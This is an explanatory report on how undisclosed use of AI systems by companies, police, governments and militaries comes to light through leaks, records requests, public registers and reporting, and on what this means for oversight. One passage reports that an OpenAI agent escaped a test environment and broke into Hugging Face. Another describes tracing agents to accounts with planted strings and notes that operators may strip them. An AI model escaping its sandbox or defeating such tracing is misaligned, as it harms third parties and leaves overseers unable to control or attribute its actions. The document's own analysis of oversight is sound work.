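# How undisclosed users of AI systems come to light, and what that means for oversight

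## What an undisclosed user is, and who could know

Many organisations use AI systems without saying so. An undisclosed user is a person or organisation that uses an AI system without the knowledge of people who have a right to know, or would probably want to. Those people may be the public, a regulator, a court, or the company that supplies the system, and they often find out by accident.

Clearview AI, an American company whose software matches photographs of faces against billions of images from the web, is an early example. In February 2020 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said on television that the tool was "strictly for law enforcement". Later that month the company confirmed that hackers had stolen its entire client list (Newcomb, 2020, *What is Clearview AI*), and BuzzFeed News reported that internal logs showed accounts for more than 200 private companies, including Walmart and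 Bank of America.

### Undisclosed to whom

Clearview knew who its users were and how many searches each had run, but the public did not. In some organisations, management did not know either. Officials told BuzzFeed News that nobody there used the tool, then asked their staff and found that somebody did.

A use can also be public but hidden from the company that built the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 187 academic papers whose authors had reached well-known AI models through unofficial resellers. Anyone who reads such a paper and its code can learn which model the researchers meant to use, but the company would see only the reseller's account. A channel (any route by which an undisclosed use becomes known) may therefore inform one party and not the others.

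Calling someone an undisclosed user does not accuse them of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues do not consider using a reseller misconduct in itself, since official access can be expensive or unavailable in a researcher's country.

### The chain of supply

A cloud host, a reseller or integrator, and the organisation a person works for may all sit between that person and the company that trained the model they use. "Supplier" here means whichever company provides the access, whether it built the model or only hosts it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats developer, deployer and end user as separate roles, because the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers.

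The developer knows most about customers who buy from it directly, because it has their account, their payment details and the text they send and receive. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) assume that a supplier's log records the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each request. The log does not show what the customer does with the answer, what other software surrounds the model, or how the customer rewrote the material before sending it.

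Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all authenticate accounts and can trace requests back to them, but Ansari distinguishes this from a full check on who the customer is. The text of those requests may also be deleted. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default retention period of at least 30 days for the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, after which the text is deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it. For a limited period, some eligible business customers can use the Fable models with no retention.

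Many organisations buy through a cloud host instead, so their contract and bill are with the host. Who sees their prompts depends on rules that can change within months. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Amazon's Bedrock service in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon's cloud division, AWS, send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review. For every earlier model on the service, the data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The requirement to share data with Anthropic has since ended. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules as of November 2026, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but the developer receives none of them.

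Google Cloud, on the other hand, still listed sharing with Anthropic as a condition for using Fable 5. How much a developer can see about the people using its model therefore depends on which host they bought it from. Google's own view of users is also incomplete. For most of its own models, it logs prompts only when an automated filter flags something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement even from that.

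Resellers separate the supplier from the user more completely. An authorised reseller has a contract with the supplier and may have to give it information about customers. The unofficial ones that Zhang and colleagues studied sell access on their own credentials, so the supplier sees many people's prompts coming from one account. Only the reseller has the payment details, which are often just a record of a transfer to someone's personal Alipay or WeChat account. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services they found. Four of the services had shut down by the time the paper was finished, and any customer records they held were presumably lost.

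An integrator builds the model into its own product. It knows who its client is, but the model's developer may know only the integrator. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, runs Claude inside its systems on classified networks, and Scientific American has asked whether anyone at Anthropic could say exactly where analysis ends and military targeting begins in those systems.

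The customer organisation and the individual user are at the far end. The organisation ought to know which of its staff have accounts, and the individual knows what the question was for. Purpose is the hardest thing for anyone further up to see, because even a supplier that can read every prompt has to guess why somebody asked.

### Where the view stops

On a classified network, the supplier may see nothing. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it cannot see how they are used or shut them down, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting the Pentagon's claim that it was a supply-chain risk that meddled in military operations. If the statement is right, Anthropic cannot check whether users on those networks follow its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

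When a model runs on a customer's own servers, the supplier is in much the same position. The supplier has a contract, the customer's name, and whatever the customer has agreed to report.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Users who do this need no supplier, so there is no account, payment or log. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company because that is easier. Chocron and colleagues count those users as traceable in principle and say only those who host the model themselves are out of reach.

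How well account identity and request tracing work depends on the adversary. Ansari rated them against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by four roles in the chain and three levels of skill. They were adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two, and did not apply to the other six. None of the twenty governance mechanisms in the study was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

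### Why oversight needs names

How well a supplier can enforce its terms of use depends on how much it knows about who is using its system. The terms forbid reselling access, but unofficial resellers do it anyway. If the supplier closes a reseller's account, it still does not know who the reseller's customers were or where they went next.

Export controls depend even more directly on identity. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers as a result. The directive had not asked for a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic probably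 had no quick and reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, since neither an email address nor a payment card establishes nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

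Clare Garvie, a privacy researcher at Georgetown Law, worried about shops using Clearview because outsiders could not tell whom a shop suspected of theft or whether that person had any redress. People who do not know that a shop ran a search on their face cannot contest the result.

The last reason is tracing misuse. This is difficult because the victim of an attack by an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) does not know which account is behind it, and the supplier, which has the account in its logs, does not see the attack. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the intrusion while OpenAI was separately looking into odd behaviour in its test, and nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected.

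Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent's activity to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as a police force, plants a distinctive string in material the agent will read, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It notes the time and asks the supplier to search its logs for the string in a narrow window around that time. A match leads to the account. If the operator rewrites incoming text to remove such strings, the body instead plants a distinctive combination of topic, tone or layout that the agent needs for its task. Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already solve single cases by ordinary means, but lack the capacity to do so for many cases at once.

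### Four tests for a channel

A channel's value to an overseer depends first on its coverage, the share of all real users it would reveal. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of users to compare against. A supplier's client list may be nearly complete for that supplier, but it doesn't cover other suppliers' customers.

Accuracy is whether those named as users really used the system in question. When Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at three unofficial resellers, 45.83% failed a check meant to identify the model behind them. Such checks are probabilistic and prove nothing on their own, but some people who paid for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and sincerely reported using it were probably using something else.

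Delay is the time between the use and someone outside learning of it. Evidence from AI services may not last long. If a supplier deletes prompts after 30 days, a channel that takes half a year will usually reveal that an account existed but little about what it was used for.

The remaining test is independence from consent, meaning that the channel still works when the user and the supplier would both rather it did not. The planted-string method fails this test because it assumes that the supplier searches its logs honestly, and Chocron and colleagues exclude colluding suppliers from their scope. A theft passes because it needs nobody's permission, but it has little else to recommend it as an instrument of oversight. The tests conflict because the parties with the fullest records are the ones whose cooperation an overseer cannot take for granted.

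### Exposure and verification

Exposure shows that some actor uses a system. Verification is stronger because it establishes, with a stated degree of confidence, whether a particular actor uses it. The two differ mainly in what one can conclude when a channel yields no evidence of use.

Suppose that 100 of 200 actors use a certain model, and that the channel raises no false alarms. If its coverage is 10%, it identifies 10 of the users. Of the 190 actors it does not identify, 90 are users, or 47%. Each actor had a 50% chance of being a user before the search, so the overseer learns very little when the channel does not identify an actor. If coverage is 95%, the channel identifies 95 users and only 5 of the remaining 105 actors are users, so not being identified is meaningful evidence that an actor is not a user.

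| Coverage | Users named | Users missed | All actors not named | Chance that an actor not named is a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 190 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 101 | 1% |

In general, if *p* is the initial chance that an actor is a user and *c* is the channel's coverage, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*). This result depends heavily on *p*. If the overseer already thinks an actor is 90% likely to be a user, silence from a channel with 95% coverage still leaves a chance of about 31%.

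Both assumptions are generous. If the channel wrongly names 5% of non-users, then at 10% coverage it names 10 users and 5 non-users, so one accusation in three is false. Coverage is also unlikely to be the same for everybody. A channel might reveal 95% of ordinary companies that use the system but only 10% of those that buy through a front company. The chance that an unnamed company of the second kind is a user is then 47%, even if average coverage is high. Uneven coverage is probably the more serious problem, because the actors an overseer most wants to rule out are often the ones with most reason to hide.

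Thefts and leaks are unlikely to provide 95% coverage. One alternative is know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a supplier to identify its customers before serving them, assess the risk they pose, keep records and report certain matters to the authorities. These rules began as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is among the works that propose extending them to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

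## From 2016: records requests and public registers reveal government use

Government bodies are easier to question than other undisclosed users, because in many countries anyone can demand to see their documents. The United States has a federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and a public-records law in every state, and Britain has its own Freedom of Information Act. A requester describes the documents they want, and the public body must search for them and either release them or name a legal ground for withholding them. The requester can appeal a refusal.

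Public records laws apply only to public bodies. Under them, a private company does not have to say what AI it uses, and a supplier does not have to name its customers, although a requester can sometimes get a supplier's contracts, invoices and emails from the agency that received them. The laws do not cover individual officials either. In *26-ORD-222* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's office rejected a complaint from a requester who had written to two of its employees personally, because it could not find that either was a "public agency".

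Agencies can refuse records requests on several standard grounds. They can withhold a supplier's trade secrets, which may include prices and technical details, and records that would reveal how the police investigate crimes. Classified material is also exempt, so requests seldom reveal military or intelligence use. Most public records laws also protect drafts and internal deliberations to some degree, and this exemption has mattered most with chatbots.

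An agency may also reply that it has no such records. Under Kentucky law the burden then shifts to the requester, according to the state Attorney General's *26-ORD-096* (2026), and an outsider rarely has much evidence to offer.

### A survey of police forces

Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016), working at Georgetown University's law school, spent a year on *The Perpetual Line-Up*, which they called the most comprehensive survey to date of police face recognition in the United States. They began by sending records requests to 106 state and local agencies. They picked agencies that public sources already linked to face recognition and added the country's 50 largest police forces (*IX. Methodology*).

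The requests asked for contracts, invoices, manuals, training material, audits and agreements with other agencies. Breadth helps here, since an agency with no written policy on a tool may still have a bill for it. Ninety agencies gave a substantive answer and released more than 15,000 pages between them. The researchers also interviewed officials and visited two of the agencies. Their published lists sort 105 agencies by response:

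| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Uses face recognition or has acquired it | 43 |
| Used or acquired it in the past | 8 |
| Plans to use it | 1 |
| Has no records and says it does not use it | 24 |
| Has no records and does not say whether it uses it | 13 |
| Refused the whole request | 1 |
| Did not reply | 15 |

The first three rows together cover the 52 agencies on which Garvie and colleagues based most of their findings. Ohio's system had been almost entirely unknown to the public for five years. In Florida, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office ran 8,000 searches a month on the faces of seven million drivers, and the county's public defender said the sheriff's office had never disclosed face recognition in the evidence it owed to defendants. Only nine of the 52 agencies said they logged searches and audited them for misuse, and only the Michigan State Police produced documents showing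 that its audits worked. Most of the other agencies probably could not have told an overseer whether their officers were misusing the system.

The denials and silences are harder to interpret. The Los Angeles Police Department had repeatedly announced face recognition projects, including a "smart car" fitted with the technology, yet it told Garvie and colleagues that it had no relevant records. They listed it as a user anyway, presumably because of those announcements. Anyone relying only on its answer would have recorded it as a non-user. New York's police acknowledged using face recognition but refused the request entirely.

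With New York added, at least 44 of the 105 agencies were current users. If all 24 agencies that denied use were telling the truth, the total could be as high as 72, counting the 28 that gave no clear answer or none at all. That puts the share of users between 42% and 69%, in a sample that the researchers had partly chosen because they already suspected its members.

A true denial can also mislead. The Vermont State Police said that it did not use face recognition, but the state was running it on driver's licence photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the Georgetown research to lobby successfully for an end to that practice, according to Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up*. Many forces had no system of their own but could search through another agency's. The researchers estimated that at least one in four state and local police departments could run searches through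 their own system or another agency's.

### Amazon's published customers

The ACLU's best-known records requests on face recognition were prompted by Amazon's own publicity. Amazon had named the city of Orlando in Florida and the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon as customers of Rekognition, its cloud service for identifying faces in photographs and video. ACLU branches in California, Oregon and Florida then requested records, which indicated that both agencies had become customers in 2017, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*.

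The sheriff's office had uploaded 300,000 booking photographs and paid Amazon between $6 and $12 a month, according to Fortune's *Critics Ask Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Technology to Police* (2018). A sum that small is unlikely to need a vote or a public tender, so the usual financial controls would probably never have drawn attention to it. The police often used the service under nondisclosure agreements, Brandom (2018) reported in *New documents obtained by the ACLU shed light on Amazon’s Rekognition project*. The records requests succeeded despite these agreements, which is the main advantage of a legal right over voluntary disclosure.

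It was less clear what counted as use. Orlando's police told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WHYY's *ACLU*, that they were running a pilot and were not using the system for investigations or in public places at the time. A contract proves that an agency bought a system, but an overseer may need different records to learn whether and how the agency used it.

Amazon had already named both customers, so the ACLU mostly learned how they had bought and set up the system. The ACLU could not get the rest of Amazon's customer list through a records request because Amazon held it.

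### From contracts to conversations

With chatbots, requesters started asking for the conversations themselves. In January 2025 somebody asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, pointing out that Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in the job. The department withheld the history, according to its response, *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

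A second request, made on the day of that refusal and limited to what Kyle had typed in his capacity as a minister, succeeded. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) sets out his questions, which included which podcasts he should appear on, why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain quantum succinctly. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) quotes New Scientist, the magazine that obtained the records, as saying the case was believed to be the world's first test of whether such laws cover chatbot conversations.

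Despite this precedent, the same department refused a March 2025 request for four other ministers' prompts to ChatGPT and similar tools. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT* (2025) confirms that the department held relevant material but rejects the request as "vexatious", a term that British law applies to requests that are simply too burdensome. This suggests that at least one of the four ministers had used a chatbot, but does not reveal which one. Requesters can challenge such refusals. In 2026 a British tribunal overturned one by another authority, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Key FOI developments from 2025* (2026).

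The largest release came from Washington State. Nate Sanford, a reporter for two public broadcasters, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). He wondered whether local governments were using such tools at all, and the answer surprised him, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2026). He had no particular official in mind, but by 2025 ChatGPT was so common that a general hunch was enough to justify asking.

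Nearly every department in two of the cities, Bellingham and Everett, provided logs. Most were mundane, but others concerned official acts. The Bellingham mayor's assistant had ChatGPT write a letter supporting a Native American nation's grant application, and about half the sentences in the final version fully or partly matched its output. In Everett, ChatGPT wrote an entire letter from the mayor urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. Everett had told its staff in July 2024 to label AI-generated material released for policy decisions, and state guidance also called for labels, but none of the documents Sanford reviewed had one. According to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*, a later story about an employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one bidder for a city contract led to an investigation in Bellingham.

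The logs had gaps that the cities could not easily have filled. They included no conversations by elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude. Lund said that the services had not saved her chats because she was not logged in, and that the work was "transitory" and did not have to be kept. Everett had paid for only four ChatGPT subscriptions, while other staff used the free version. A request for invoices, like the ones Georgetown sent in 2016, would not have revealed the free users.

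Some logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history. This suggests that employees were collecting their own records, in which case the completeness of the release depended partly on their honesty.

Chat logs can show what a government used AI for better than almost any other document. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (December 2026) described logs from Kingsland, Georgia, that the publication Transformer had obtained. The city had passed an ordinance on data centres without a public hearing, and ChatGPT had written most of it. The city manager later asked the chatbot to reword a text so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. A contract or an account record would have shown only that the city used ChatGPT.

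### Whether a chat is a public record

Washington's law was unusually favourable to Sanford. It covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", and in 2015 a court applied it even to automatic logs of when an agency's computers went online, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*. Officials elsewhere have read their own laws more narrowly.

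In Louisville, Kentucky, a requester asked for the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's staff. The city refused, and the state's attorney general upheld the refusal in November 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) compares an employee's prompts to notes on a yellow pad, which the law exempts and employees may keep or destroy. It also exempts the chatbot's answers as preliminary drafts, because city policy requires a human to review all of them.

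The requester objected that typing into another company's software is a conversation with an outsider, which would fall outside the exemption for internal notes. The attorney general replied that ChatGPT is a tool, like a notepad. A footnote leaves open whether an output could be a final document in a city with a different policy. A policy meant to make AI use safer therefore also removes the raw conversations from public view. If employees ignored the policy and produced a final document straight from the chatbot, the public would have a better claim to see the chat but no way of knowing it existed.

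Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records reached a similar result in February 2026. The public broadcaster WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs, and the office largely accepted the governor's argument that the logs were working papers and internal deliberations, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). WITF received a single log from a pilot programme involving 175 employees. In it, an employee asked for a summary of an article on housing, and some of the content resembles the governor's later housing plan. The administration said the chat had not meaningfully influenced the plan. Melissa Melewsky, a media lawyer, said every chat remains "presumptively public" unless the agency proves an exemption.

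Records requests can still reveal who uses AI despite these rulings. In arguing that the chats were exempt from disclosure, Louisville and Pennsylvania both admitted that staff used ChatGPT, and Pennsylvania also disclosed how many licences it had and roughly what they cost. But the public lost the ability to find out what staff had used ChatGPT for.

Public bodies elsewhere have been inconsistent. The Texas transport department released many employee conversations with AI in 2025. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Department of Government Efficiency refused to release prompts used in drafting policy, and the city of Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats. As of September 2026, no American court had published a decision on whether public records laws cover such conversations, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations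 with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

A federal memo may matter more than any of these refusals, because people can only obtain records that have been kept. In August 2026 the US National Archives, which regulates how long agencies keep documents, told agencies that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". Prompts and answers may still count as records if they influence an agency's wider work, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that agencies do not have to keep material from AI used for "personal convenience".

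The person who typed a chat will often be the one who decides whether it was influential. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create such records effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. That autumn, two senior House Democrats pressed for records of the president's own use of AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

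Britain has taken nearly the opposite position. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the British law, published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Under this guidance, if staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the answers are subject to the law, and an authority must search any tool that saves them. The authority should also move official material out of the chatbot and into its own records system. This would help with Lund's problem only if officials stayed logged in.

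### Registers

Public registers can reveal government use of AI without anyone having to suspect it and file a request. Since an executive order of December 2020, most US federal agencies have had to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists each use's name, description, status and technique. In one entry, the agency says it is adding Google's Gemini to its office software, so readers can learn which supplier's models its staff can use.

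The lists have often been incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 agencies in December 2023. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of those agencies gave complete information for every use. Some lists included systems that the agency later decided were not AI.

Totals vary with what agencies choose to count. The government's combined inventory had about 700 entries for 2023, well below the GAO's figure, and more than 1,700 for 2024. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security systems.

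Britain's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool and how it affects decisions. It began as a voluntary scheme in 2021, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By late November 2024 the public register still had only nine records. A year earlier, a National Audit Office survey had found that 37% of 87 government bodies, about 32, had deployed AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the standard covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about it, which excludes uses such as Peter Kyle's questions about podcasts. Even so, the register was clearly missing a large part of what it was meant to contain.

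The European Union's AI Act requires a database of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in policing, education, employment and public benefits. Suppliers must register these systems, and public authorities must register their own use of them. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entries go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. An overseer inside government may therefore be able to look up a police force's system when a journalist cannot. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on these high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

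### How far requests and registers reach

The two methods have different weaknesses. A requester needs a reason to write to a particular body. Amazon's publicity provided one for Rekognition, Kyle's interview provided another, and Georgetown started from press reports and vendors' announcements. Sanford's requests show that a requester needs much less to go on when a product is in widespread use, but he still had to ask city by city. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, and he wrote to nearly a dozen. Such requests must cover only a tiny share of the country, though nobody could measure that share precisely.

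Registers should cover more than records requests do, because every agency within their scope has to disclose its use. They are less reliable when an agency does not know what its staff are doing. In 2021 the GAO found that 13 of 14 federal agencies whose staff used outside face recognition systems could not say which ones. An official compiling Everett's inventory from its purchase records would likewise have missed its staff's use of ChatGPT.

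A released chat log is about as accurate as evidence of use can be, since it contains the text itself and often the dates. Registers are less reliable, as the GAO's audit showed.

Delays vary more than one would expect from the legal deadlines. Britain allows 20 working days, and the department took all 20 for each of the two requests about Kyle, so his prompts came out eight weeks after the first request. Some of the Washington logs dated from 2023 but became public only in August 2025, when Seattle was still releasing its share in instalments. Those logs survived because they were saved in the employees' accounts. If the only copy had been in a supplier's system with a 30-day retention limit, even Britain's timetable could have been too slow.

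It is harder to judge how far disclosure through a records request depends on the agency's consent. The agency has to answer, and courts can enforce that duty, but it also runs the search, decides what counts as a record and chooses which exemptions to claim. The Los Angeles police, for example, sent a useless reply. A register depends even more on the agency, which has to recognise its own system as AI and then report it.

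Advocates of registers reply that most of these failures come from weak enforcement, and that legal duties backed by audits can fix them. Some evidence supports this. The British register grew from nine records in late November 2024 to 33 by January 2025, after the Guardian reported that no department had added one since the scheme became mandatory. The rule had been in force for nine months with little effect, so the publicity probably mattered more. Everett's unlabelled letters also fit the advocates' argument, because the city had a labelling rule that staff did not follow consistently.

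In the United States, the inventory more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, after the GAO's audit and new White House instructions on reporting. Agencies were also adopting AI quickly in that period, so better compliance alone cannot explain the increase. To separate the two effects, an auditor would have to sample agencies, search their contracts, network traffic and staff accounts for AI, and count how much of it was missing from the inventory. This would give an approximate measure of the inventory's coverage, at least for ordinary departments. It would not cover the armed forces and intelligence agencies, because the rules let them keep their systems off the public list.

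## From 2018: insiders and reporters reveal military and intelligence use

Reporters and their sources provide most of what the public knows about AI in armed forces and intelligence agencies, which records requests seldom reach. Police contracts can be secret too. New York City's comptroller, citing security, did not disclose the police department's contract with Palantir, and the contract never went to the city council for approval. The public learned of the work from documents leaked to BuzzFeed News, according to Type Investigations (2018).

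Reporters get these stories in several ways. A supplier's employees may object to a military contract and describe it to a journalist, usually anonymously. Someone with access may leak sales records or internal emails. Officials also talk anonymously, some because they disapprove of what they describe and others to put pressure on a supplier during a negotiation. Other stories come from public documents, such as papers by military researchers and tenders from ministries.

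However, anyone who relies on a tender to identify suppliers can miss a major one. In 2021 Israel invited bids for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion programme to move the computing of ministries and security bodies to commercial clouds. Microsoft lost to Amazon and Google. Yet the Defence Ministry kept buying from Microsoft, including for sensitive work that no other cloud company handled, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*.

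### Palantir in New Orleans

In February 2018 the reporter Ali Winston revealed in The Verge that the New Orleans police had been using Palantir's software for six years to predict who would shoot somebody or be shot. The CIA's venture capital firm had given Palantir seed money, and the Pentagon had used its software to predict where roadside bombs would be in Afghanistan and Iraq.

An analyst would enter a nickname, a phone number or part of a licence plate. The software then used police records, recorded jail calls and social media to find connections between people. The analyst judged who was most at risk. The city used this method to list about 3,900 people. The police chose some of them for a scheme that offered job training and threatened prosecution if they offended again.

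Key members of the city council, whose job included overseeing the use of city data, did not know about any of this. Palantir had provided the software free through the mayor's philanthropic programme, so the deal never went through public procurement, and a request for invoices would probably have turned up nothing. Defence lawyers were also unaware. In one gang member's trial, the government handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence without mentioning Palantir, a source familiar with the case told Type Investigations.

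The programme had left some public traces. James Carville, a political consultant and paid adviser to Palantir, praised it on a California radio station in 2014, and Palantir mentioned "network analysis" for the city in its 2015 philanthropy report. But Winston found no public presentation in which the company described forecasts about individuals in detail. The programme was less closely guarded than a classified one, and it stayed secret partly because nobody in a position to object had connected these traces.

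Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office announced that it would not renew the agreement. Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering, asked a court to reconsider because the prosecution had disclosed nothing from Palantir. Hickerson's lawyer told Type Investigations (2018) that a prosecutor had admitted at the hearing to being an "end user" of the system. The district attorney's office insisted that the software had played no part in the case.

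### Google and Project Maven

On 6 March 2018, a week after the New Orleans story, Gizmodo reported that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Project Maven, which the Pentagon had set up in April 2017, used machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in video that human analysts had no time to watch. The story began with Google's own staff. According to anonymous sources in Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, somebody had described the work on an internal mailing list the week before, and some employees were outraged.

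The Pentagon would not name its contractors, but Google confirmed its involvement on the day of the report, according to *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018). The company described a pilot that used open-source software on unclassified data, "for non-offensive uses only". Outsiders had no way to check that description. The work had been hidden for less than a year, since the Maven team only began looking for commercial partners in the summer of 2017.

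About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against building "warfare technology", and a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, according to Best Practice AI, which cites CNN. Few disclosures of this kind have had such a clear effect on a supplier.

The effect on the Pentagon was much smaller. The project continued after Google's involvement ended, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) refers to "Palantir's Maven" as a system used in the war against Iran. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Google removed a statement from its ethics policy that it would not use its AI for weapons and surveillance.

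### Llama in Chinese military papers

Google had a contract with the Pentagon, and employees knew about it. When Chinese military researchers adopted Meta's open-weight model, Llama, Meta had no contract with them and no employees who knew about the use.

Chinese researchers revealed their own use of Llama 2 by publishing papers. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some of them from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The six had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for intelligence analysis and, later, for planning, training simulations and command decisions. Two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described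 using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics, and another paper covered the model's use in policing.

The first paper had been public for about five months when Reuters reported on it on 1 November 2024. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized". Meta had few means of enforcing its terms because it could not take back a file already on somebody else's computer, as a supplier can close an account. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, made the same point about the licence and urged governments to watch for military use of open models.

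A paper by the developers is good evidence of which model they used, since they had little reason to misstate it. It is weaker evidence of military use, because they did not say whether any unit had put ChatBIT into service. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this, and Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities.

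Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that companies use to train such models. The comparison is not quite fair, because adapting a finished model to a special task usually takes far less data than building it, and Llama already had the general abilities the researchers needed. Pineau was right, though, that the paper did not show how much the army had gained.

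Software could apply this method to far more papers than two reporters can, by searching them for the names of foreign models. A 2023 count by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. Zhang and colleagues found the customers of unofficial resellers in a similar way. But the method depends on researchers choosing to publish which models they used. An army that dislikes the attention can tell its scientists to leave out the model's name, or to publish nothing.

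### Microsoft, OpenAI and the Israeli military

The most detailed disclosures so far concern Israel and came in stages. In January 2025 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication working with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported on leaked sales records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The documents showed that dozens of army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Since August 2023 these had included GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

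The Israeli military had been buying GPT-4 for about 17 months before the public found out. For the first five of those months, OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" use, but the military's contract was with Microsoft, on Microsoft's terms. OpenAI told reporters it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That can be true of any customer who buys through a host such as Microsoft.

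According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army's monthly consumption of Azure's AI services was seven times the pre-war level in October 2023, when the Gaza war began, and 64 times the pre-war level by March 2024. In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of average monthly consumption, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The Associated Press (AP) published its own investigation in February 2025, based on internal company data, documents and interviews. The AP put the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 at nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military stored with Microsoft had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

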